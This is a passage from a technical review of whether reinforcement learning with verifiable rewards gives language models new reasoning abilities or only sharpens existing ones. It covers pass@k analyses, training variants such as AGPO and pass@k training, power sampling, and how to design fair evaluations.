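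They then gave 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. On 181 problems, at least one model failed, and on 41, all 11 base models failed. These problems are not exceptionally hard for people. GPT-5 rated their median difficulty at 4 out of 10, using a procedure that earlier work had found to agree well with human judgment.

For each trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted how many of its own base model's failures it could solve in 1,024 attempts.

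| Trained model | Base model's failures | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |

Two Qwen3 models trained on a stronger model's chains of thought solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models failed to solve, so models of this size can solve such problems. The comparison is loose, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues say, because the models differ in much more than the training method.

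They count every problem in the right-hand column as an extension of the base model's abilities. That is too generous, because the base model might have solved some of these problems in another 1,024 attempts. Coverage usually keeps rising slowly with more attempts. If doubling the attempts from 1,024 to 2,048 would solve 7% of the remaining problems, an unchanged model would also score 7% on this benchmark. The results for DeepScaleR and ProRL are therefore compatible with no extension. Skywork's 21% is harder to explain this way, but only a second run of its base model could show whether extra attempts account for it.

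One of the two sources of these problems is DeepScaleR's training data, so some of the trained models had probably practised on them, which makes the small gains more striking. The models had no hints or easier versions to start from in this test, and ordinary training offers little direct help with problems this hard. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork did better because its developers used a higher temperature and controlled entropy during training, which would have made the model try more varied approaches. But Skywork is also larger than the other three models, so its size could be the reason instead.

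### How better steps can open new problems

A model does not have to succeed on a hard problem during training to become able to solve it. It can get better at the individual steps by practising on easier problems. If a solution needs M steps, and the model gets each one right independently with probability s, then the whole solution succeeds with probability

p = s^M

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this the multiplicative barrier. The chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so a model that is fairly good at every step can be hopeless at the whole problem. For a problem with 30 steps:

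| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole problem | At least one success in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 0.002% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.12% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 4.2% | ~100% |

Raising the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the whole solution about 45 million times as likely. A problem that was out of reach at any practical number of attempts becomes one that the model solves about once in 24 attempts.

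The training signal can come from shorter problems. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.5 solves a three-step problem in 12.5% of attempts, so about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. GRPO can reinforce those successes, and the improvement in each step then carries over to the longer problem. That improvement is sharpening, because the model could already do each step half the time, but the solution to the long problem is new for practical purposes.

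Liu's no-free-lunch theorem does not account for this possibility. Two researchers can agree on what happened to a model but disagree about whether it learned anything new, because one is looking at steps and the other at whole problems.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that every step must be right the first time, but reasoning models often go back and correct errors. It also assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can identify which steps to take. If a problem depends on one idea that the model produces once in a million attempts, executing the other 29 steps perfectly will not raise the model's success rate above one in a million.

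Wang and colleagues tested the account with four invented systems of calculation that were unlikely to have been in the models' pretraining data. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, and each expression is a move forward or back. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or BACK(ec). The other three were based on the rotors of an Enigma machine, knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and the turns of a Rubik's cube.

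One study trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems with one operation each, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations. The models saw no multi-step problems, hints or worked solutions during this training.

Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average on these problems was about 60%. Chance cannot explain this change, since 128 failures put the earlier rate below about 2.3%. The product of the success rates on separate steps also predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

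This is clear evidence that reinforcement learning can make hard problems solvable through practice on easy ones, but weaker evidence that the problems were out of reach before. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. It would usually fail all of 128 attempts, but would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who gave base models up to 1,024 attempts, would probably have counted that problem as solved.

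The tasks also suit the theory unusually well. A model that can combine two elements only has to repeat that operation, whereas competition mathematics often requires finding a plan. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills in ways it could not before. Wang and colleagues count it among the studies that found large pass@k gains on synthetic tasks, but their own explanation requires only that the model's steps become more reliable.

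Even this training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept these skills. By the same formula, getting worse at one operation lowers the success rate on every longer problem that uses it.

### Supplying the first successes

When a problem has no easier parts to practise on, someone can show the model how to solve a few similar ones. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined such examples with reinforcement learning in three rounds. In each round, they

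- drew 256 attempts per training problem, three times over, to find which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never;
- fine-tuned the model on between 20 and 43 solutions by a teacher model, all for problems that it solved rarely or never;
- ran GRPO on a range of difficulty that included the unsolved problems and, in most rounds, enough solvable ones to give a signal.

The worked solutions can help even if a problem stays hard. If they raise its success rate from 0.01% to 1%, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one correct attempt rises from 0.08% to 7.7%. GRPO can then raise the success rate further.

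Cai and colleagues applied the procedure to five models with seven or eight billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. The five base models had 538 failures in total. After training, 226 of these became successes, but 38 problems that the base models had solved became failures, leaving 350 unsolved. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas in ordinary training losses outnumber gains.

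The paper's numbers are not fully consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the problem-by-problem count starts at 86. The discrepancies largely cancel out across the five models, for which the scores imply that the total number of unsolved problems fell from about 544 to 371.

A more serious doubt is whether the tests measured the base models' full ability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained for reasoning, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts, while DeepSeek's older R1-Distill-Llama-8B averages 50.4% in a single attempt. A score that low suggests that something in the test, such as the prompt or a length limit, stopped the model from giving answers it could have reached. If so, some of the gains from reinforcement learning could come from learning to finish a response in the required form, which a few dozen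 worked examples might well teach.

The experiment also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Cai and colleagues compared the full procedure with the base model and with ordinary RLVR, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone. The teacher provided few examples, at most 103 per model over the three rounds, and GRPO was needed to make the new approaches reliable. But on the problems the model had never solved, the teacher wrote the first correct solutions.

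## Can other methods improve the first attempt without losing success over many?

Ordinary RLVR rewards each attempt separately, so its objective does not preserve the rare solutions that matter at large k. Several methods change the training to keep these solutions. Another approach leaves the base model unchanged and alters only the sampling, which also tests how much of RLVR's gain requires training.

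### Training on pass@k

The most direct remedy is to make pass@k the training objective, rewarding a set of attempts if at least one is correct. Walder and Karkhanis do this in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), as do Zhipeng Chen and colleagues in *Pass@k Training* (2025).

Suppose the model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct. The training program can consider every selection of k attempts, give a selection a reward of 1 if it contains a success, and credit each attempt with the average reward of the selections that include it. A correct attempt always gets 1. A wrong one also gets some credit, because it sometimes shares a selection with a correct one. The difference between the two is

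C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

With eight attempts and k = 4, this difference is 0.57 if one attempt is correct, 0.29 if two are, and 0.03 if four are. It is zero if five or more are correct, because every selection of four then contains a success. The model therefore stops learning from problems it already solves in most attempts.

On average, such training follows the gradient

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × ∇p

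The factor in front is the marginal value of p from the earlier section. For k = 4, a problem with p = 0.01 gets nearly eight times as much weight as one with p = 0.5.

Walder and Karkhanis found that Gemma-2 models trained with a larger k solved more of the hard problems. They also found that starting with a large k and lowering it during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. Zhipeng Chen and colleagues report that following pass@k training with ordinary training also improved pass@1.

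Training for pass@k with a fixed large k can lose much of the gain on the first attempt. In the earlier example with two strategies, ordinary training pushes the probability of strategy A from 0.70 towards 1, which raises pass@1 from 28.6% towards 40%. The best probability for pass@8 is about 0.73. At that value the model still uses strategy B, but pass@1 rises only to 29.8%. A model can do well on both scores only if it also gets better at carrying out the strategies or at choosing between them.

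Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor objective. The factor k(1 − p)^(k − 1) is never negative, so on any one problem the update points in the same direction as in ordinary RLVR and differs only in size. It also cannot make up for a lack of successes. The model learns from the correct attempts it samples, so ∇p itself shrinks in proportion to p, and the strength of the whole signal is roughly

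k × p × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

This is also the probability that exactly one of k attempts succeeds. For k = 8, it peaks at 0.39 when p is 1/8 and is only 0.0008 when p is 1 in 10,000. If every attempt in a group fails, every selection has a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing.

Yu is right that pass@k training won't discover solutions the model never samples. But the losses at large k are mostly on problems the base model occasionally solves. For these, the size of each update matters, because problems share parameters and those with larger updates have more influence over them. The two-strategy example ends at 0.73 instead of 1 only because the weights differ.

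### Learning mainly from wrong attempts

Another approach relies mainly on wrong attempts. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues separated RLVR into two parts, one that raises the probability of correct attempts and one that lowers the probability of incorrect ones. As Xu and colleagues describe the analysis, the second part moves probability away from wrong responses and redistributes it according to the model's existing preferences.

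This does limited damage because of how the softmax function works. Lowering the log-probability of a sampled token v reduces its raw score in proportion to 1 − π(v), where π(v) is its probability, and raises the score of every other token u in proportion to π(u). The reduction is proportional to 0.7 for a token with a probability of 30%, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. The grammar and routine algebra in a wrong solution therefore stay almost intact, and the alternatives that were already most probable gain the most.

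Xu and colleagues say that negative reinforcement alone improves the first attempt slowly, can be unstable, and needs a base model good enough to find the right answer by elimination. Zhu's combined method, W-REINFORCE, therefore keeps a reduced reward for correct attempts.

Xu and colleagues' own method, Asymmetric Group Policy Optimization (AGPO), also varies the rewards with the difficulty of the problem. A correct attempt has a reward r of +1 and a wrong one −1. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the advantage of attempt i is

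A_i = (r_i − μ) / √(σ² + δ²), minus 1 if the attempt is wrong

The constant δ limits how large the first term can become. With δ = 1, a single correct attempt among eight gets +1.46, compared with +2.65 in GRPO. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct attempt gets +0.21. If all eight fail, each gets −1, whereas GRPO gives each zero.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems and drew 256 attempts per test problem.

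| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | Olympiad, pass@1 | Olympiad, pass@256 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 96.7% | 25.0% | 74.4% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| GRPO | 76.2% | 94.7% | 37.5% | 72.0% | 28.4% | 73.3% |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.3% | 96.6% | 36.9% | 75.1% | 27.9% | 73.5% |
| AGPO | 77.2% | 96.6% | 38.6% | 75.3% | 30.1% | 76.8% |

On MATH, the base model overtook GRPO at eight attempts but did not overtake AGPO until 256, and then by only 0.1 points. Both methods that emphasise wrong attempts kept GRPO's gain in pass@1 and avoided nearly all of its loss in coverage. These results provide little evidence that training expanded ability beyond the base model's, since AGPO leads by about two problems on AIME 2024 and by less than a point on Olympiad. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost more coverage in training, AGPO came closer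 to the base model's pass@256 than GRPO or W-REINFORCE did.

JD, the company where several of the researchers work, also used AGPO to train a model that labels how relevant an advertised product is to a search. GRPO raised the model's pass@1 from 78.0% to 80.2% but lowered its pass@4 from 84.2% to 83.7%, while AGPO reached 80.5% and 85.0%. Because there are only three labels, random guessing would get a pass@4 of about 80%, so the differences in pass@4 are weak evidence about reasoning.

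It is also possible to keep positive rewards but favour unusual solutions. Tan, in *Reasoning with RL vs Sampling*, a set of lecture slides, describes an "unlikeliness reward" that multiplies the reward of a correct attempt by

1 − β × (G − rank) / G

where G is the size of the group and the most probable attempt has rank 1. With β = 0.25 and eight attempts, the most probable attempt keeps 78% of its reward if it is correct, and the least probable keeps all of it. The correction needs at least one correct attempt to work on, so it faces the same limit as pass@k training.

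### Leaving risky problems alone

Zhou proposes ignoring the reward on hard problems instead of learning from the failures on them. The method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, gives the untrained base model eight attempts at each training problem. If at least one succeeds, the method uses ordinary GRPO on that problem. If all eight fail, it ignores the reward and only penalises the model being trained for drifting from the base model on that problem. It repeats the check every 100 steps, which adds about 1% to the number of attempts.

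The check is crude. It classifies a problem with a success rate of 5% as risky about two-thirds of the time, and in Zhou's runs it excluded 70% of the problems from ordinary training. The reported scores on Omni-MATH are nevertheless better than GRPO's at every k:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 22.4% | 39.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, average of three runs | 25.1% | 36.8% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
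| With anchoring, average of three runs | 29.0% | 42.9% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Simpler measures did less well in single runs. A drift penalty on all problems gave 23.8% with one attempt and 70.3% with 256. Dropping the risky problems gave 26.7% and 70.5%, so the anchor itself helps somewhat, by Zhou's figures.

These results need independent confirmation, partly because of the unexplained match with Yue and colleagues' published scores. The gains over GRPO at 256 attempts are also very similar across the three runs, at 4.7, 4.8 and 4.6 points. If the test set is the same 821 problems, those gains differ by less than two problems, whereas chance alone would normally cause larger differences between separately trained models.

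Zhou's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Bayesian Boundary Gating, which kept coverage by concentrating training on the kind of problem that Zhou's method shields. Both may work because they change how much the model learns from easy successes, but no experiment has compared them directly.

### Power sampling

If RLVR mainly makes a base model's likely responses more likely, a program should be able to produce a similar effect by favouring those responses when it samples. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with no training, answer key or verifier. If the base model gives a complete response x the probability p(x), they aim to sample it with probability

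p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is the power distribution. With their setting of α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α raises the probability of each next token to the same power, but this doesn't produce the power distribution. Suppose a model can give one response that begins with A, with a probability of 40%, or three that begin with B, with a probability of 20% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the weights of A and B as first tokens are 0.4^4 and 0.6^4, so the model picks A only 16% of the time. Under the power distribution, the weights are 0.4^4 and 3 × 0.2^4, so A is picked 84% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, because a token can look promising on average but lead only to mediocre continuations.

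Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities. The program

- writes a block of 192 tokens with the base model at a temperature of 1/4;
- picks a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrites everything after it;
- accepts or rejects the new version, and repeats this step and the previous one ten times;
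- adds another block and starts again, up to 3,072 tokens.

It accepts a new version y in place of the current version x with probability

min(1, [p(y)^α × q(x | y)] / [p(x)^α × q(y | x)])

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. A more likely version tends to win, but the q terms correct for the fact that some versions are easier to propose than others. With enough repetitions, the samples would follow the power distribution exactly.

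Karan and Du compared one response from this procedure with one from a GRPO model trained on MATH:

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
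| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, base | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, and lowering the temperature alone achieved most of that. On HumanEval, which the GRPO training had not targeted, power sampling solved six more problems than GRPO with one Qwen model and ten more with the other. Its lead of nearly 60 points with Phi is much less impressive than it looks, because GRPO had made that model worse at programming than its base model.

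Power sampling also did well over several attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1. It was also higher than the base model's until the two converged at the largest k. On HumanEval, GRPO had a higher pass@k than the base model until 16 attempts.

The method generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where T is the length of the response in tokens, B is the number of tokens per block and N is the number of rewrites per block. At the average length on MATH500, 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many. The multiplier grows with length, to 40 at 3,072 tokens and 130 at 10,000, so the long chains of thought of current reasoning models would require a great deal of compute. Karan and Du point out that one pass of GRPO training over the same problems takes about as much compute, but a developer only has to train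 the model once, while the extra sampling is repeated for every question. For the same number of tokens, a user could also take a majority vote among about nine ordinary attempts, which Karan and Du leave out of their main comparison.

Later work tries to reduce the computation this takes. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the rewriting with a lookahead that tries several continuations of each candidate token. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly near the points where the model is most uncertain, since rewrites that start elsewhere seldom change much.

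### Why does power sampling work?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that practical samplers never get close to the power distribution. They ran Karan and Du's procedure for 400 steps and found that, at large α, it almost never accepted a new version unless that version was more likely, and then got stuck. It therefore moved towards a likely response instead of sampling in proportion to p^α.

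They tested the accuracy of Power-SMC, a faster method that extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically replaces unlikely ones with copies of likely ones. They compared it with a cruder rule that generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps only the four most likely and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the cruder rule scored 70.0% and Power-SMC 70.6%, against 63.1% for low temperature alone. The comparison omits GRPO and the original sampler's accuracy, so it does not show that Karan and Du's results fail to replicate. It suggests that the gains come from selecting likely responses and do not depend on the exact distribution.

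Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely, using the base model's own log-probabilities as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% at low temperature, but Phi scored only 43.6%, below its 46.6% with Power-SMC. The pretrained Qwen model collapsed into very short responses. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so the power distribution favours shorter responses. Karan and Du's responses were longer than the base model's, at 679 tokens compared with 600, which is another sign that their sampler's output is still far from the power distribution.

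The method may have kept its coverage because it stopped short of sampling accurately at α = 4. In the fine-tuned Qwen model, pass@k fell as α increased, although an α of 1.5 improved it at large k. Accurate sampling at α = 4 might therefore cause some of the same loss as RLVR.

Sharpening can also make a majority vote less accurate. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight base-model attempts per problem and weighted each vote by p(x)^3, the correction needed to estimate results for α = 4 from ordinary samples. The weighted vote did worse than an unweighted vote in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, weighting lowered a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model's score on competition mathematics from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% it scored with a single attempt.

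This happens because the probabilities of long responses differ enormously. If one response is 100 times as likely as another, its vote counts a million times as much, so a single response usually decides the result. Several moderately likely derivations can agree on the right answer and still lose to one very likely mistake. In one setting, the average weight on correct attempts rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, while the right answer went from 13.2 points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7.2 points behind. But the experiment reweighted only eight ordinary attempts, so fresh samples from a power sampler might give a different result.

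### What a match with GRPO implies

Karan and Du's results support the sharpening account on these benchmarks. Most of GRPO's gain on MATH500 could be obtained from the base model without information about which answers were right. Karan and Du also found that GRPO's responses clustered where the base model's likelihood was highest.

Reinforcement learning and power sampling still favour different responses. Talwar and colleagues give the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β as proportional to p(x) × e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward. The power distribution is proportional to p(x) × p(x)^(α − 1). A verifier's reward therefore multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, however unlikely the response was, whereas power sampling makes a correct response more likely only if the base model already prefers it to the alternatives.

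This difference matters most for problems with many steps. In Wang and colleagues' five-step example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If the other 70% is split evenly among seven mistakes, exact sampling at α = 4 raises the success rate to 92% per step and 66% for the whole problem. If one mistake has a probability of 50% and another 20%, the same sampling lowers the success rate per step to 11%, and the problem becomes practically unsolvable.

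An RL-trained model's success on problems that its base model failed 128 times could therefore reflect sharpening in one case and something more in the other. Wang and colleagues' invented systems of calculation would be a good way to test this. Karan and Du tested power sampling only on standard benchmarks, against GRPO models trained only on MATH.

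## How can an evaluation separate sampling efficiency from new capability?

A newly solved problem can reflect more efficient sampling or new capability, depending on how often the base model could already solve it and how many attempts count as practical. An evaluator therefore has to set the number of attempts in advance and estimate the success rate on each problem before and after training.

### Choosing the problems and settings

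Both models should attempt the same problems, and neither should have seen them in training. Recent contests and program-generated problems are the safest choices. The problems also have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. A set of only the base model's failures, such as *MATH-Beyond*, leaves the most room, but a fair comparison requires running both models again, because some of those failures will have been due to chance.

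A base model can also fail because it handles the prompt badly. In Yang's tests, the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B did not properly finish 78% of its responses. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 26 points higher with one attempt and 38 points higher with 128, but much of that gain could come from learning to stop. To rule this out, an evaluator can try several prompts and temperatures for each model on separate problems, then test each model with its best setting. It also helps to report results with identical settings, because the difference between the two comparisons shows how much of the gain came from a better fit to the prompt.

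The limit on response length can even decide which model comes out ahead. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Limit per response | Base model's responses cut off | Trained model's responses cut off | Trained model's lead, one attempt | Trained model's lead, most attempts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (64 attempts) |
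| 16k tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (256 attempts) |
| 32k tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (64 attempts) |

A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong, so a tight limit lowers the score of whichever model writes more, which here was the base model. More than half of the trained model's 19-point lead at 8k tokens disappeared at 32k, and the base model's lead at large k was statistically reliable only at 32k. On programming problems with a limit of 2k tokens, the trained models ran out more often and did worse than the base model at every k up to 64.

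### Intervals for the whole curve

A crossover means that the trained model leads at a small k and trails at a larger one. Error bars drawn separately at each k can't establish both at once. They also don't account for the fact that estimates at neighbouring values of k rise and fall together because they reuse the same attempts.

Yang's method starts with the difference between the two models' scores on each problem. It gives each problem a random weight, uses that same weight at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times to estimate how far the whole difference curve could move by chance. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve with 95% probability. The method treats a crossover as established if the band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

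Some of the best-known crossovers do not meet this standard. Yang used 1,000 problems to retest the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' main comparison. The base model overtook each of them between 25 and 74 attempts, but for three of the four, the loss could be due to chance. The loss for the 7B Qwen model was narrowly significant, but not after correcting for the number of models tested. The other three crossovers may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a loss of one or two points.

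As with a single model's score, adding problems helps more than adding attempts at the same ones. Yang estimated that a comparison using about a million attempts would detect a loss like DeepScaleR's at 16k tokens 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per model on each problem. With 1,000 problems and 512 attempts per model on each, it would detect the loss only 49% of the time.

A small benchmark can leave even a large difference uncertain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one method beat the base model by 5.9 points at 256 attempts, but the 95% interval ran from −0.3 to 10.7.

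The interval also has to be wider if the question is about problems of this kind in general. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Repeating the test would always give 50%, but the score on a new set of problems would vary. Ye notes that questions about whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning usually need the wider interval.

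An interval cannot make up for attempts that the evaluator did not draw. Ye shows that if k is far larger than the number of attempts per problem, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k, because any unsolved problem might have a small positive success rate. Yang fitted a statistical model to 256 attempts per problem and predicted that, at 4,096 attempts, one GRPO-trained model would lead the base model by 1.2 points and a fine-tuned model would trail it by 0.3. When Yang drew all 4,096 attempts, the GRPO model trailed the base model by 0.3 points and the fine-tuned model led it by 0.8. The forecasts' intervals were about six points wide, too wide to establish which model would lead.

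### Sampling the changed problems again

An evaluator who wants to know what training changed needs a list of the problems gained and lost, and many entries on such a list can be noise. If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.005, the chance that it fails all of 256 attempts is

0.995^256 ≈ 28%

Suppose a benchmark has 100 such problems and training doesn't change the model's chance of solving any of them. On average, the trained model would appear to gain 20 problems and lose 20 others.

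Evaluators can fix this by using the first run only to find problems that seem to have changed, then giving both models fresh attempts at them. If a problem with p = 0.005 is on the "lost" list by chance, the trained model will solve it within 1,024 new attempts more than 99% of the time. Giving extra attempts to only one model, as Yue and colleagues did with five MATH500 problems, biases the comparison towards that model.

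Fresh attempts can also help measure how new a gain is. If the base model fails 1,024 times, its success rate is probably below 0.3%. If the trained model succeeds in 5% of its fresh attempts, the rate has risen at least seventeenfold. In 100 attempts, the trained model would then have about a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once, compared with at most about 25% for the base model. For someone limited to 100 attempts, the gain is new in practice, whatever mechanism produced it.

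Not every problem in a benchmark needs thousands of attempts. Yang drew 256 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, then 4,096 new ones at each of the 700 that at least one model had rarely or never solved. The other problems were almost certain to be solved within a few hundred attempts, so they could not affect the comparison at large k. This took less than a third of the attempts needed to sample every problem 4,096 times.

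How an evaluator summarises the list also matters. Wu and colleagues report gains as a share of all the problems the trained model solved, which is 2% for the second version of ProRL. The share of the base model's failures that the trained model solved, 5.7%, is a better indicator of whether training can produce new successes. If evaluators publish the number of successes on every problem, readers can calculate both figures and pass@k at any k up to the number of attempts, and can apply Liu's diagnostic for crossovers.

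For mathematics, someone still has to check whether the rare correct answers come from sound reasoning. CoT-Pass@K and Cover@τ can help, but the first is limited by its judge and the second by the chosen threshold. On a newly solved problem, one sound solution is better evidence than several correct answers that nobody can explain.

It also helps to train a second copy of the base model by another method. If neither copy solves problems that the base model could not, the benchmark may have too little room for improvement. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data with the reinforcement learning algorithm DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. On Minerva, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but fine-tuning led by 66.9% to 55.1% with 256 attempts. The benchmark therefore had room to show broader coverage, but DAPO did not produce it.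 As with distillation, though, the fine-tuned model learned from solutions that the DAPO model did not have.

### Comparing models at equal compute

Two models given 100 attempts each do not use equal compute if one writes four times as much per attempt. Reinforcement learning can make responses longer or shorter. In Yang's tests with a 32k-token limit, the Skywork model hit the limit in 7.6% of responses, compared with 2.8% for its base model, while DeepScaleR hit it less often than its base model did.

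A simple correction is to plot the score against total tokens. If a model's responses average L tokens, a budget of B tokens allows about B/L attempts, so the score to compare is pass@(B/L). Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts at 1,000 tokens each, and the trained model solves it in 5% of attempts at 4,000 tokens each. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the base model gets four attempts and has about a 7.8% chance of solving the problem, while the trained model gets one attempt and has a 5% chance.

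| Budget | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 attempts each | 27.6% | 56.0% |
| 64,000 tokens each | 72.6% (64 attempts) | 56.0% (16 attempts) |

The trained model performs better per attempt but worse per token. Tokens are a reasonable measure here because the two models are the same size. Models of different sizes should be compared by computing operations, and products with different prices by money spent.

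When a verifier checks each attempt as it arrives, the user can stop at the first success. The expected number of tokens is then L/p, which is 50,000 for the base model and 80,000 for the trained one. The security company Irregular proposed the same idea for tests of hacking ability. Its measure, cost per success, is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This is undefined for a task that a model never solves, and an average over many tasks mostly reflects the easy ones.

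Cost per success also depends on how long each attempt may run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this with Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. On difficult tasks, the cost per success was high under tight limits because few attempts could finish. It fell as the limit rose, then increased again as failing attempts used more tokens without recovering. A comparison at a single limit can therefore favour one model only because that limit suits it.

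On some tasks, more attempts cannot make up for attempts that are too short. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) introduces PASS@(k,T), where k is the number of attempts and T is the number of rounds in which an agent can interact with its environment. On questions that required comparing facts, a second attempt without any interaction raised the base model's score by only 0.5 points, while one round of interaction raised it by 26.3 points. If the evaluation had varied only k, the model would have looked almost incapable of answering these questions.

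### What carried over from base models to reasoning models

Pass@1, pass@k and majority voting require only a model's outputs and a way to check or compare them, so they apply to any kind of model. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the same pass@k estimator that Chen and colleagues used for short Python functions in 2021 to compare agents before and after training on tasks with many steps.

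A comparison of agents has to match the limit on interaction as well as the prompt and the number of attempts. The multi-turn study gave both models the same limit and told them what it was before they started, so they could plan for it.

Long attempts also make large values of k expensive. Brown and colleagues could draw 10,000 attempts per problem because their models wrote short solutions. In AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, if a model solves a task 1% of the time, it would cost about $3,000 to run the 299 attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Many agent evaluations therefore use five or ten attempts, which is too few to draw conclusions about rare successes.

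### Matching the score to the use

Pass@k suits tasks such as formal proofs, where a verifier can reliably check each attempt and failed attempts do little harm. Majority voting suits questions with a single answer that can be compared across samples, and pass@1 suits cases in which the user will act on the first response.

Unattended work needs a stricter score. An agent that handles the same kind of request every day has to succeed every time, and the chance that all k attempts succeed is

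pass^k = p^k

averaged over the problems. With c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate for a problem is C(c, k)/C(n, k). A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Two models with the same pass@1 can perform very differently over repeated attempts. One might always solve half the problems and never the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's pass@8 and pass^8 are also 50%, but the second's are 99.6% and 0.4%. The second is far better for proof search, where one correct attempt is enough, but almost useless for payroll, where every run must be correct.

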